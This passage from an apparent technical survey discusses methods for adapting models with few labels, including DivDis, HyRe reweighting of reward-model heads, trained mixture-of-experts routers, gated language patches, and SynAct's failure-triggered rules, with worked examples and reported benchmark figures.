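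Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every training photograph had the usual background. Ordinary training got 7.0 per cent of the worst group right, while DivDis got 82.4 per cent with 16 labels. With four labels, DivDis beat deep feature reweighting and ordinary training on extra examples, which each had 128 labels, though it had the advantage of also using unlabelled photographs of birds on unusual backgrounds. Choosing between two models trained without the penalty reached only 36.0 per cent, so the labels helped little unless the heads had learned different rules.

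DivDis did less well on the original CelebA data, which includes some blond men, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0 per cent. A method that gives extra weight to the examples a first model got wrong reached 81.1 per cent when the researchers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy, but only 40.6 per cent when they chose them by average accuracy.

### The dependence on unlabelled data

DivDis also needs unlabelled data in which the competing features are roughly independent. With two equally common labels, independent heads agree on half of the examples. If 75 of 100 unlabelled photographs show an animal on its usual ground, a head that recognises animals and a head that recognises the ground would agree on all 75, so the penalty would push at least one of them towards some other rule.

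In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used pairs of digits and vehicles to test how results change with how often the digit matches the label in the unlabelled images. DivDis did best when the digit matched the label in half of the images. D-BAT, a rival method that makes each new model disagree with the earlier ones as often as possible, did best when the digit never matched. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these conditions. A developer can't easily check how often a cue like the digit matches the label, because that requires labels for the unlabelled data.

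Accuracy also depended on the choice of network. On Waterbirds and another image benchmark, using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. More labels would not have helped, because Benoit and colleagues already assumed that the best available head was always chosen.

They also found no meaningful benefit from using more than two heads, although Lee and colleagues had found some on images made of four parts, each of which predicted the label. Going from two heads to four raised the best head's accuracy from 66.5 to 75.1 per cent for the part showing house numbers, but only from 51.5 to 53.4 per cent for the hardest part, where random guessing would get 50 per cent.

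### Hypothesis reweighting

Hypothesis reweighting (HyRe) gives every head a weight instead of keeping only one, and it needs no unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues designed it mainly for reward models. People disagree about what makes a good response, so a reward model trained on everybody's preferences can repeatedly mispredict what one group wants.

HyRe's heads differ because each contains a small network with fixed random weights, called a prior network. The output of head $k$ is

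$$f_k(x) = p_k(h(x)) + g_k(h(x))$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of features from the shared network, $p_k$ is the prior network and $g_k$ is a small network that learns. During training, $g_k$ adjusts to the random values from $p_k$ so that the sum fits the labels. On unfamiliar inputs, nothing forces $g_k$ to make the same adjustment, and the heads can give different answers. Lee and colleagues had also tried penalising agreement, as DivDis does, but in early experiments this often made the heads diverse and inaccurate. With prior networks, 100 heads added about 550,000 weights to a model with 2 billion, or 0.03 per cent.

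To adapt the model, a program runs the labelled examples through it once and adds up each head's loss $\mathcal{L}_k$. The heads then receive the weights

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-\mathcal{L}_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\mathcal{L}_j}}$$

and the model's output is the weighted sum of theirs. For classification and preferences, HyRe uses the 0-1 loss, which simply counts errors, so each extra error divides a head's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others.

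The table shows three heads that make 0, 2 and 4 errors on the labelled examples. It then shows what happens if an annotator adds one wrong label that only head A disagrees with.

| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the original labels | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Weight | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Errors after the wrong label | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Weight with 0-1 loss | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Weight if the wrong label counts by cross-entropy | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.11 |

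Head A keeps most of the weight under the 0-1 loss. For the wrong label, the last row uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which multiplies each head's weight by the probability the head gave to the label and then rescales the weights. Head A gave the wrong label a 1 per cent chance and the other two heads were almost certain of it, so one annotator mistake removes most of the weight from the best head. The 0-1 loss prevents this because a single label can add at most 1 to a head's loss.

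Lee and colleagues compared the two losses on three datasets from RewardBench, a collection of preference tests for reward models. With ten labels, the 0-1 loss gave accuracies of 71.3, 90.3 and 95.2 per cent, against 62.3, 87.5 and 93.2 for cross-entropy. But with only one label, cross-entropy was more accurate on two datasets and tied on the third. The 0-1 loss can only use one label to divide the heads into those that got it right and those that got it wrong, so the heads' confidence, which cross-entropy also uses, may help.

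How strongly the rule favours accurate heads also matters. When Lee and colleagues multiplied all the losses by 100, nearly all the weight went to the heads with the fewest errors, and average accuracy was 92.9 per cent with either one label or 20. Under the standard rule, average accuracy rose from 92.7 per cent with one label to 93.7 per cent with 20.

### Results on preference data

RewardBench contains 27 datasets, and HyRe sets separate weights for each. The table gives overall accuracy for a reward model with 2 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

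| Version | 2 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| 100 heads with equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe with 1 label per dataset | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe with 5 labels per dataset | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe with 10 labels per dataset | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best weights, found with the test answers | 93.1% | 97.2% |

Adding the heads made the smaller model worse even before any labels were used, and one label per dataset made it worse still. With five labels, it scored only 0.1 points above the original. An older model of the same size, however, improved from 84.5 to 85.3 per cent with the first label. One label also made HyRe worse at choosing between summaries of texts. Its choices beat a random summary 61.4 per cent of the time with equal weights, 60.0 per cent with one label and 63.5 per cent with 16.

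Lee and colleagues emphasise that HyRe beat the best reward models of these sizes with one to five labels per dataset. But the original models received no labels from the test datasets, and even five per dataset add up to 135. Applying the right weights also requires knowing which dataset an input belongs to. On the hardest chat comparisons, the smaller model still scored below the original after ten labels, at 74.7 per cent against 77.2.

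Another experiment compared HyRe with models that were each fine-tuned on the full training set of preferences for either helpful or harmless responses.

| Model | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 68.0% | 52.2% |
| 100 heads with equal weights | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| HyRe with helpful labels | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| HyRe with harmless labels | 64.2% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on helpful preferences | 73.0% | 32.6% |
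| Fine-tuned on harmless preferences | 32.1% | 73.3% |

Fine-tuning clearly performed best on the preference it was trained for but did worse than guessing on the other. This goes beyond ordinary forgetting, probably because the two sets of preferences conflict, since the most helpful answer to a dangerous request can also be the most harmful. HyRe's gains and losses were much smaller. Compared with equal weights, its harmless version gained 6.8 points on harmlessness and lost 2.1 on helpfulness. Fine-tuning is therefore the better choice for someone who cares only about harmlessness and has thousands of labels, but HyRe is safer for a model that has to serve both purposes.

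### Comparison with labels in the prompt

A developer can also put the labelled examples in a language model's prompt, which requires no training. Lee and colleagues compared this approach, using the small general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini, with HyRe on the 8-billion-parameter model. On a dataset about questions a chatbot should not answer, ten labels raised HyRe's score from 58.6 to 71.3 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's from 44.4 to 64.7, a larger gain but a lower final score. On a dataset about refusals, the labels helped HyRe more, raising its score by 6.3 points compared with 2.8 for GPT-4o-mini.

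Prompting was less predictable. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.4 per cent on the first dataset with 10 examples in the prompt, 41.2 with 20 and 62.6 with 40.

A model may also make little use of the labels in its prompt. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes reward models that received a user's past comparisons in their prompts. The models' scores hardly changed when the researchers reversed every label to represent a user with the opposite tastes. HyRe cannot ignore labels in this way, because reversing ten of them would give ten errors to a head that previously had none.

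HyRe is one of several ways to describe a person's preferences with a few numbers. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) lists four methods that use labelled comparisons to place each user in a low-dimensional space. The paper's own small ranking model matched personalised reward models using only the user's existing history, with no labelled comparisons.

### The range of functions the heads cover

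HyRe's weights are positive and add up to one, so for any input the combined output lies between the lowest and highest outputs of the heads:

$$\min_k f_k(x) \;\le\; \sum_k w_k f_k(x) \;\le\; \max_k f_k(x)$$

Reweighting therefore cannot correct an error that all the heads share. Fine-tuning can, but it needs enough labels to choose among far more possible functions.

Lee and colleagues showed this trade-off on an artificial task. Each input was a list of five numbers. In the training data, all five were positive for one class and negative for the other, which meant that many different rules fitted the data equally well. The test inputs mixed positive and negative numbers, and a randomly chosen linear rule set the labels. HyRe was more accurate than fine-tuning when there were few labels from the new task, but less accurate when there were many. The same happened with Camelyon17, a set of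 tissue images in which the test images come from a new hospital. HyRe did better with four and eight labels, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number rose towards 32.

*Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) reports a similar pattern for attention heads, the parts of a language model that control which earlier words it draws on. They are unrelated to prediction heads. In one text-classification test, reweighting attention heads beat LoRA by 24.6 points with ten labelled examples but by only 1.0 with 100. In another, a variant of LoRA beat reweighting by four points with 100 examples.

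HyRe gave almost no improvement on four other datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the test data differs from the training data in realistic ways. On CivilComments, the dataset of toxic and harmless comments, worst-group accuracy was 58.1 per cent with and without reweighting. Results for Amazon reviews, satellite images and wildlife photographs changed by at most 0.1 points.

Lee and colleagues suggest that these changes in the data are structural, whereas HyRe suits cases where people interpret the same task differently. A head trained on mixed preferences may happen to match one group's taste, but random differences between heads are less likely to produce a better detector of animals in front of a new camera. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the 72.5 per cent that deep feature reweighting reached on CivilComments. That method can give each feature any weight,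 so the network may have contained useful features that no mixture of the heads could use. However, it also used group labels, which HyRe did not have.

Before paying for labels, a developer can check for this problem by seeing whether the heads disagree on the failing slice. Even if the heads disagree, reweighting them may not help, because they may all be using the wrong features.

Lee and colleagues also calculated how many of the 100 heads effectively contributed after 20 labels. The average was 43, compared with 76 on a test of C++ code, where the heads mostly agreed, and 22 on a set of deliberately misleading instructions, where they disagreed more. Reweighting helped most on datasets where few heads kept much weight. Adding heads brought diminishing returns. With 20 labels, average accuracy was 90.9 per cent for five heads, 93.0 for 25 and 93.7 for 100.

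### Training a router on error types

HyRe uses the same weights for every input in a dataset, while a mixture of experts has a gate that adjusts them to each input. In large language models, this gate is called the router, and it makes a separate choice for each token. If $x$ is the token's list of internal values, $s_i$ is the score of expert $i$ and $S$ is the set of experts that the router selects, the layer's output is

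$$\sum_{i\in S} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in S} e^{s_j}}$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. Changing the scores can bring in an expert that was idle, as well as change how much the active ones count.

Qorib, Aji and Ng (2024), in *Efficient and Interpretable Grammatical Error Correction with Mixture of Experts*, trained a router to recognise types of grammatical error. They had noticed that an ordinary model sometimes got worse at prepositions as it got better at punctuation, and hoped that separate experts would reduce this interference. Their router has two outputs. One predicts the type of error at each token, and the other chooses among seven experts in each layer. The training loss is

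$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{correction}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{type}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}}$$

The second term penalises wrong predictions of the error type, and the third penalises routing everything to a few experts. The method requires far more than a few labels. The training set had about 2.4 million sentences, and a program called ERRANT supplied the error types.

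The router identified the error type correctly 92.5 per cent of the time, and the experts specialised. On punctuation errors, the best expert was right 83.7 per cent of the time and the worst 33.3 per cent. On one standard test, the model with experts had an F0.5 score of 71.7, compared with 70.4 for an ordinary model. F0.5 gives more weight to avoiding wrong corrections than to finding every error.

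The error types contributed little to that gain. When Qorib and colleagues removed the type loss, the average score over four tests changed from 51.25 to 51.22 with one router design and from 51.24 to 50.49 with another. They ran each version only once. The main benefit of the error types is that a developer can see which experts handle which errors. A developer might then be able to replace the punctuation experts without changing the others, but Qorib and colleagues did not try this.

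### Updating only the router

A language model that already has experts may have a better route through them than the one it uses. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary training can miss such routes. Experts that the router doesn't select produce no output, so the loss doesn't reflect whether they would have done better. The usual penalty for uneven use of experts doesn't either, because it depends only on how often each expert runs.

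They tested this with correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. For each token, they compared the model's usual route with 32 alternatives that used the same number of experts, and recorded the probability each route gave the solution's next token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 128 experts per layer, the route hardly mattered for most tokens. But for the 6.9 per cent of tokens where the alternatives gave the next token a low average probability, its probability was 40.2 per cent with the usual route and 60.6 per cent with the best route.

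That gap overstates what a better router could achieve. The best of 33 routes will look good partly by luck, and the researchers identified it using the correct next token, which a router does not have. The usual route was the best of the 33 for 0.8 per cent of these tokens, compared with 3 per cent if the routes were ranked at random. But it was in the top ten for 36.7 per cent, slightly more often than chance, so it was closer to average than consistently bad.

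Yoon and colleagues then trained only the router in the final layer, less than 0.001 per cent of the model's weights, on about 2,000 solutions. The model had written these solutions, and the researchers used automatic checks instead of human labels to select the correct ones. At each difficult token, the program sampled alternative routes and formed a preference pair from the best alternative and the current route. It then applied a version of the DPO loss that gave more weight to larger improvements. The router learned to favour the experts that appeared only in the better route.

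On two sets of competition problems, the updated models were slightly more likely to solve a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. The improvement exceeded the margin of error for only some numbers of attempts, and Yoon and colleagues present it as evidence that better routes exist, not as a practical method. In a follow-up analysis of solutions written by the original model, the updated router picked the best route for 1.9 per cent of difficult tokens, up from 0.6 per cent. But the average probability the model gave to difficult tokens fell from 37.5 to 35.0 per cent, although the update also slightly changed which tokens counted as difficult.

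Training the router on the model's loss for each token can also supply the missing information. *Cross-Entropy Guided Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this raised the Granite model's average accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 2.1 points compared with fine-tuning that kept the original routing scores frozen.

### Whether routing carries information about correctness

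Changing which experts a model uses can change its answer without making the answer depend more on what is true. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) studied nine mixture-of-experts models that had to judge whether a step in a worked solution was correct. They used 290 pairs of solutions, one with a correct step and one with an error. In the eight models where they could test it, a simple classifier distinguished correct from incorrect steps fairly well using only the router's scores, so the router receives information related to correctness.

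The researchers then replaced the router's scores for one solution with scores recorded from another. When they did this in every layer, the judgements of all nine models moved, on average, towards the other solution's label. A simpler explanation than a transfer of information about correctness is that the replacement made the models less certain. If a model leans towards "correct" for the right step and "incorrect" for the wrong one, any disturbance that makes it less certain will move both judgements towards the middle, and so towards the other solution's label.

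To separate these explanations, Du and colleagues kept the step being judged the same and inserted scores from a correct step and from an incorrect one, both taken from another problem. If the scores carried usable information about correctness, the two insertions should have different effects. Replacing scores in one layer produced no clear difference in any model, and replacing them in every layer produced a clear difference only in GPT-OSS-20B. The test could detect such information elsewhere, since replacing the values that one layer passes to the next produced the expected difference in eight of the nine models.

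This does not rule out correcting errors through the router, because a swap inserts scores from a different problem, while training can teach the router a new response to the current one. But it does mean that a change in the model's answers is weak evidence that a new route is better. A stronger test would compare the trained router with a random routing change of the same size, on problems not used in training.

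## Written corrections applied through a gate

A written rule can supply a meaning that none of the experts has learned, such as "bomb" as praise in a restaurant review. It can also include the condition under which it applies: "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". It is hard to get a model to use this rule on "The tacos were the bomb" and ignore it when the police find a bomb in the restaurant. Murty and colleagues did this in 2022 by training a gate to estimate whether a rule's condition holds for each input. Language models at the time could not reliably follow such rules from a prompt. Current models are much better at it, but they still apply some rules in the wrong places, and some recent systems still use a gate.

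### How a language patch works

A language patch has a condition $c$ and a consequence $q$. An override patch gives the label directly, as in "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative". A feature-based patch gives the model information, such as "food is good", but the model still has to predict the label, because a review can praise the food and be negative overall because of the service.

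Murty and colleagues started with T5-large, a language model from 2019, and trained it as an ordinary classifier. They then trained two heads on top of its encoder, the part that reads the text. The gating head takes the review $x$ and the condition, and estimates the probability $g(x,c)$ that the condition holds. The interpreter head takes the review and the consequence, and produces new label probabilities $\mathcal{I}(x,q)$. The final prediction is a weighted average of these and the original model's probabilities $f(x)$:

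$$\text{Fix}(f,x) = g(x,c)\,\mathcal{I}(x,q) + \big[1-g(x,c)\big]\,f(x)$$

The table shows how this might work for the "bomb" patch, using made-up values.

| | "The tacos were the bomb" | Police find a bomb in the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Gate's probability that the condition holds | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Interpreter's probability of "positive" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Original model's probability of "positive" | 0.20 | 0.20 |
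| Final probability of "positive" | 0.875 | 0.24 |

The interpreter is badly wrong in the second column, but the gate gives it so little weight that the prediction hardly changes. Override patches don't need an interpreter because their consequence is already a label.

If there are several patches, the program calculates a gate score for each and applies only the highest-scoring patch. Developers can add, edit or delete patches without retraining the model.

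### Why the training data contains nonsense words

Both heads need training, but only once, before anyone writes a real patch. The researchers wrote templates for patches and reviews, and a program filled them in to produce labelled examples. For the gating head, training maximises

$$\log g(x, c_i) - \sum_j \log g(x, c_j)$$

where $c_i$ is a condition that holds for the review and the $c_j$ are randomly chosen conditions that do not.

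The interpreter could fit examples like these without learning to use patches. If every review that calls the food "greasy" is negative, the interpreter can learn to associate "greasy" with negative reviews and ignore a patch that explains the word. The program therefore replaces such words with invented ones, such as "wug" and "zubin", whose meanings change from one example to the next. "Wug" food is good in one example and bad in another, so the interpreter has to use the patch to get both right.

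The model could also make the opposite mistake and ignore the review, predicting "positive" whenever the patch contains "food is good". To prevent this, the researchers built the examples so that the consequence alone carries no information about the label.

Murty and colleagues found that, on examples where the patch supplied information the model needed, a model trained with the nonsense words was right 70.6 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent for one trained without them.

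### Results on slang reviews

One test used Yelp reviews containing "bomb", "dope" and four other slang terms. The researchers wrote a simple patch for each term. As a control, they used 67 sentences containing the same terms in their ordinary senses, such as "The manager was a dope".

| Method | Accuracy on slang reviews | Accuracy on control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.1% | 100% |
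| Text-matching rules that replace slang with plain words | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| Patches placed in front of the review, with no gate | 85.2% | 70.1% |
| Patches applied through the gate | 93.2% | 100% |

The third row shows why Murty and colleagues thought a gate was necessary. When they put the patches in front of the text, T5 often copied the label a patch suggested, whether or not the patch applied. An informal check suggested that GPT-3, one of the largest language models then available, had the same problem.

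Gains elsewhere were smaller. Patches about star ratings raised accuracy on reviews containing the word "star" from 93.1 to 94.5 per cent, and two other patches raised accuracy on clothing reviews from 89.6 to 90.1 per cent.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

Murty and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model on up to 128 labelled examples from each slice. Fine-tuning needed more than 100 examples to match a single patch on the star-rating reviews. It also needed more than 100 to match seven patches on a second task, deciding whether a sentence says that two people are married.

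Sixteen labelled examples were enough for the slang reviews. But as the researchers added more, accuracy on the control sentences fell sharply and varied widely between runs, which suggests that the model was learning to treat words like "bomb" as praise regardless of context.

This comparison probably overstates the advantage of the patches. The original model was already right on 93 per cent of the star-rating reviews, so if the 100 labelled examples were typical of the slice, the model had misclassified only about seven of them. A developer who labelled only errors might need far fewer examples. The fine-tuning also appears to have used no examples from outside the slice, and adding reviews with ordinary uses of "bomb" could have preserved accuracy on the control sentences. However, the patches also required people to read 10 to 20 errors before writing them, and to write the templates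 that trained the two heads.

### Calibration of the gate

The marriage task exposed a weakness in the gate. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when the model misses a married couple or wrongly reports one. In the patches, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two people.

| Patches in use | F1 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.5 |
| None (after training the gate and interpreter) | 61.4 |
| If $p_1$ and $p_2$ have a son, then positive | 66.8 |
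| If $p_1$ is the widow of $p_2$, then positive | 63.6 |
| If $p_1$ and $p_2$ have a daughter, then positive | 61.9 |
| If $p_1$ is the son of $p_2$, then negative | 58.9 |
| If $p_2$ is the son of $p_1$, then negative | 57.5 |
| If $p_1$ is the daughter of $p_2$, then negative | 50.7 |
| If $p_2$ is the daughter of $p_1$, then negative | 49.4 |
| All seven | 72.9 |

Six of the seven patches, used alone, left the model worse than the original. Part of that loss came from the extra training, which had lowered the model's score by four points before anyone applied a patch. Compared with the model after that training, the three positive patches improved performance and the four negative ones reduced it.

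The researchers traced the problem to poor calibration. A gate is well calibrated if, among inputs it scores at 0.9, the condition holds about 90 per cent of the time. This gate gave high scores to conditions that did not hold. But it often ranked them correctly, so a better patch usually took precedence when all seven were available.

Suppose the sentence is "Maria is the widow of Tom" and the original model gives a probability of 0.7 that they were married. The gate scores the condition "$p_1$ is the daughter of $p_2$" at 0.6, which is far too high, and the widow condition at 0.9. With only the daughter patch, the probability of marriage falls to 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. With both patches available, only the widow patch is applied, and the probability rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97.

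Even with all seven patches, the gate was often wrong. When patching changed a prediction, the chosen patch's condition held only 43 per cent of the time. When the new prediction was correct, the condition held 72 per cent of the time, so more than a quarter of the successful corrections came from a rule that did not apply. Of the patches that made any correct changes, the widow patch had the lowest rate, with only 20 per cent of its correct changes made on sentences that met its condition. Perhaps the gate was treating "widow" as a sign of marriage in general.

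A developer with some labelled examples can recalibrate a gate without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each score by a constant $T$:

$$g' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{g}{1-g}\right)$$

If the condition holds for only 60 per cent of the inputs scored at 0.9, then a temperature of $T = 5.4$ lowers those scores to 0.6. But temperature scaling cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so it would not correct the widow example when only the daughter patch is available. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, which can lower all the scores of a gate that fires too readily.

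Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested temperature scaling and Platt scaling on small language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. For one such model, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.189. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.037 and Platt scaling to 0.046. The calculation is the same for a patch gate's scores, although these tests used the models' answers to ordinary questions.

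### Rules in the prompts of current models

Language models can now follow simple conditional rules from a prompt, and some seem to do so through a gate-like step. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three open models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat" and eight examples. They then copied one layer's internal values from one run into another.

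Copying values from a run whose number failed the condition flipped the answer almost every time. Another test copied values from a run whose number met the condition but whose rule had "dog" and "cat" swapped. That run had answered "cat", but copying its values left the answer as "dog". The layer therefore represented whether the condition held, not which word to output. This result met the researchers' criteria in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language. They found no equally separate step for choosing the word, because a direction that switched between "dog" and "cat" did not work for "fox" and "owl".

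The conditions in real rules are often ambiguous, unlike whether a number is greater than 5. Delaunay asked models whether the patient in each of 300 emergency-room notes required immediate care. The notes described 100 life-threatening, 100 urgent and 100 minor cases, and only the life-threatening ones counted as a yes. Five models, each with at least 3 billion weights, answered yes for every life-threatening case, but also for 72 to 100 per cent of the urgent ones.

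Delaunay then reworded the question to say that urgent and minor cases did not count. False alarms on urgent patients disappeared, and accuracy rose by 15 to 25 percentage points, but only to between 84% and 97%. If the models still classified the minor cases correctly, all the remaining errors must be emergencies that the reworded rule missed, between 10 and 49 of the 100 life-threatening cases.

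Long lists of rules cause further errors. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules, such as word counts and required phrases. With 80 rules, no response from any model followed them all. That standard is very strict, since a model with an independent 95 per cent chance of following each rule would follow all 80 less than 2 per cent of the time. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) also found that models followed individual instructions fairly accurately but were less likely to follow every instruction in a set as the number of instructions grew.

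Eliav's rules applied to every response, but most rules in a set of corrections are irrelevant to any given input. Kutomanov (2026) describes a closer test in *Instruction Capacity*, where GPT-4o mini had to follow a list of rules, each requiring it to replace one word with another wherever it appeared in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 rules before its accuracy on individual replacements fell below 95 per cent, or about 18 when every word needed replacing. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so these numbers are weak evidence about current limits. Kutomanov also describes AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark built from real AI agents' instructions, including "if..., then..." rules. The best model tested followed fewer than 30 per cent of the instructions in full.

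Newer models do better on some kinds of rule. *MultiVerse* (2026) added behavioural instructions to agents' tasks and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke rules about when to ask for clarification only 1.1 per cent of the time. On average across all models, clarification rules were still among the three most violated categories, along with rules about response content and rules about procedure.

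### Growing libraries and conflicting rules

Each rule added to a library makes it more likely that some gate will fire by mistake. If every gate fires by mistake on 2 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, seven rules will produce at least one false match on 13 per cent of inputs, and 50 rules on 64 per cent. The time needed to run the gates also grows in proportion to the number of rules. Murty and colleagues suggest using a fast similarity search to pick a few candidate rules and running the gate only on those.

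Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, searched more than 105,000 content moderation rules in this way. A program extracted the rules from about 300,000 labelled examples, and each rule states when it applies, the usual mistake and the correct decision. For each post, the system retrieves the most relevant rules and adds them to the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The test set had 1,500 posts and dozens of detailed categories.

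| Rules in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Random rules | 57.0% |
| The same 50 rules for every post | 63.1% |
| A short summary used for every post | 69.4% |
| The most relevant rule | 65.8% |
| The 10 most relevant rules | 82.1% |
| The 30 most relevant rules | 79.2% |

Even random rules helped the small model, perhaps because they showed it how the company uses its categories. Random rules made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which improved from 67.6 to 90.4 per cent with ten relevant rules.

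With ten relevant rules, the share of harmless posts that Qwen3-8B flagged rose from 6.4 to 7.1 per cent, or about four more of the 566 in the test. That difference is too small to be sure of an effect, but Sun and Zhang also give examples of retrieved rules that led the model to flag harmless posts. The short summary lowered the rate to 5.2 per cent, so it may be the better choice where wrongly removing a post is the more serious mistake.

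Two patches can also apply to the same input and require different answers. For example, the review "The food was good, service not so much" meets the conditions of both "If food is good, then label is positive" and "If service is bad, then label is negative". Murty and colleagues' system would apply the patch with the higher gate score, so it would choose the food patch if the scores were 0.97 for food and 0.95 for service. But the gate score measures how likely a condition is to hold, not how much the patch matters. To control the outcome, a developer would have to rank the patches by priority or write another one for mixed reviews.

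The system applies one patch at a time, so it also cannot combine patches that depend on each other. Murty and colleagues give the example of a rule that caviar counts as food and a rule that caviar has spoiled if a reviewer calls it overpowering. Putting both rules in a prompt lets the model combine them, but the developer has less control over which one the model follows when they conflict.

### SynAct

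*SYNACT* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) reduces the risk of misapplying rules by using a rule only after an agent has failed. The method is also meant to direct an expert's limited time to the decisions that matter most.

The agent attempts each training task eight times. A program finds points where several attempts had reached the same situation and then took different actions, and checks whether those actions led to different endings. It measures this by the mutual information between the action $A$ and the outcome $O$:

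$$I(A;O) = H(O) - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,H(O \mid A=a), \qquad H(O) = -\sum_o p(o)\log_2 p(o)$$

Here $n_a$ of the $N$ attempts took action $a$, and the entropy $H$ measures how much the endings vary. The score is high if knowing the action makes the ending easier to predict. The table gives examples with two actions and two possible endings, X and Y.

| Endings of four attempts with action 1 | Endings of four attempts with action 2 | Score |
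|---|---|---|
| Four X | Four Y | 1 bit |
| Three X, one Y | One X, three Y | 0.19 bits |
| Two X, two Y | Two X, two Y | 0 |
| Four X | Four X | 0 |

The endings are final states, such as the last database query, so the score can be high even if X and Y are both wrong. A score based on success would be zero whenever all eight attempts failed, which is when the agent most needs help. With only eight attempts, chance alone produces an average score of about 0.12 bits when there are two actions and two possible outcomes, so the program ranks decisions instead of accepting every score above zero.

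The program sends the highest-ranked decisions to the expert in a single call, with examples of what happened after each action. The expert writes a rule of two to four lines and a one-sentence description of the mistake it prevents. For a game about crafting items, the rule included checking that all ingredients are in the inventory, to prevent attempts to craft without them.

At test time, the agent first attempts the task without the rule. If it fails, the same model acts as the gate by comparing the failed attempt with the description of the mistake. If they match, the agent tries again with the rule in its prompt. After each round of training, the expert can revise the rule and remove lines that new evidence contradicts, resolving conflicts in the text before the agent sees it.

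### What SynAct improved

Liu and colleagues tested four small and medium-sized models on four benchmarks: database queries, the crafting game, shell commands and customer service. Accuracy rose in all 16 settings, by an average of 8.3 percentage points after one round. The average gain at the best of ten rounds was 11.7 points, but choosing that round required the test results, so 8.3 is the fairer figure.

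There were no losses because, by design, a successful first attempt counts as a success whatever happens later. The rule requires a reliable way to tell that an attempt has failed. The benchmarks provide one, and a coding agent might have a set of tests, but a classifier that has mislabelled a review usually has no comparable check.

Rules that are always in the prompt have no such protection. One rival method, which adds stored lessons to every prompt, lowered a small model's accuracy on database queries from 47.6 to 30.0 per cent. SynAct's own rule also turned 32 to 36 correct answers into wrong ones when the researchers applied it to every attempt on that benchmark.

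Much of SynAct's advantage therefore comes from the gate. The rules from two rival methods gained 4.6 and 5.0 points over 12 settings when Liu and colleagues put them behind the same gate, compared with 8.2 for SynAct. How decisions are scored seems to matter less. After one round, choosing decisions at random, by how much the actions varied, or by success gave about the same gain as choosing them by mutual information, between 6.6 and 7.6 points.

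Choosing decisions by mutual information helped more when the expert corrected test tasks one at a time. On the customer-service benchmark, the agent succeeded on 24 of 138 tasks with this method, compared with 14 when the program picked the decision where the agent's actions varied most. A single badly chosen correction is wasted, but an expert who sees dozens of decisions at once can still find the common mistake.

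### Gates that miss

To check SynAct's gate, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether a sample of failures matched the described mistake. On three benchmarks, the gate caught every failure that Claude identified as a match, and Claude agreed with the gate 58 to 86 per cent of the times it fired. On database queries, the gate caught only 22 per cent of the matches Claude identified. Forcing the rule on failures that the gate had rejected repaired only 15 to 21 per cent of them, so the gate missed fewer possible repairs than the 22 per cent figure suggests.

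How readily a gate should fire depends on the cost of a mistake. If applying a rule correctly gains $b$ and applying it wrongly costs $h$, it is worth applying when

$$g > \frac{h}{b+h}$$

SynAct's gate can apply corrections liberally because a wrong decision wastes only a second attempt at a task the agent has already failed. If applying a correction wrongly does three times as much harm as applying one correctly does good, the gate should apply a correction only when the probability that it is right exceeds 0.75. This threshold is reliable only if the gate's probability estimates are well calibrated.

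The rule can also be wrong. When the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the rules instead of Opus, the average gain across eight settings fell from 8.8 to 4.9 points on the tasks where the gate fired. One of Sonnet's rules for shell commands recommended what the evidence showed to be a mistake. That rule did no harm, but only because the gate never found a failure that matched the rule's description.

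The "expert" in all these experiments was an AI model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, so the results do not show how well people would do the job. In one example, the evidence for a round was about 27,000 characters, which a person could read in well under an hour, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether a human expert would write an equally useful rule from it.

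## Learning from human takeovers of robots

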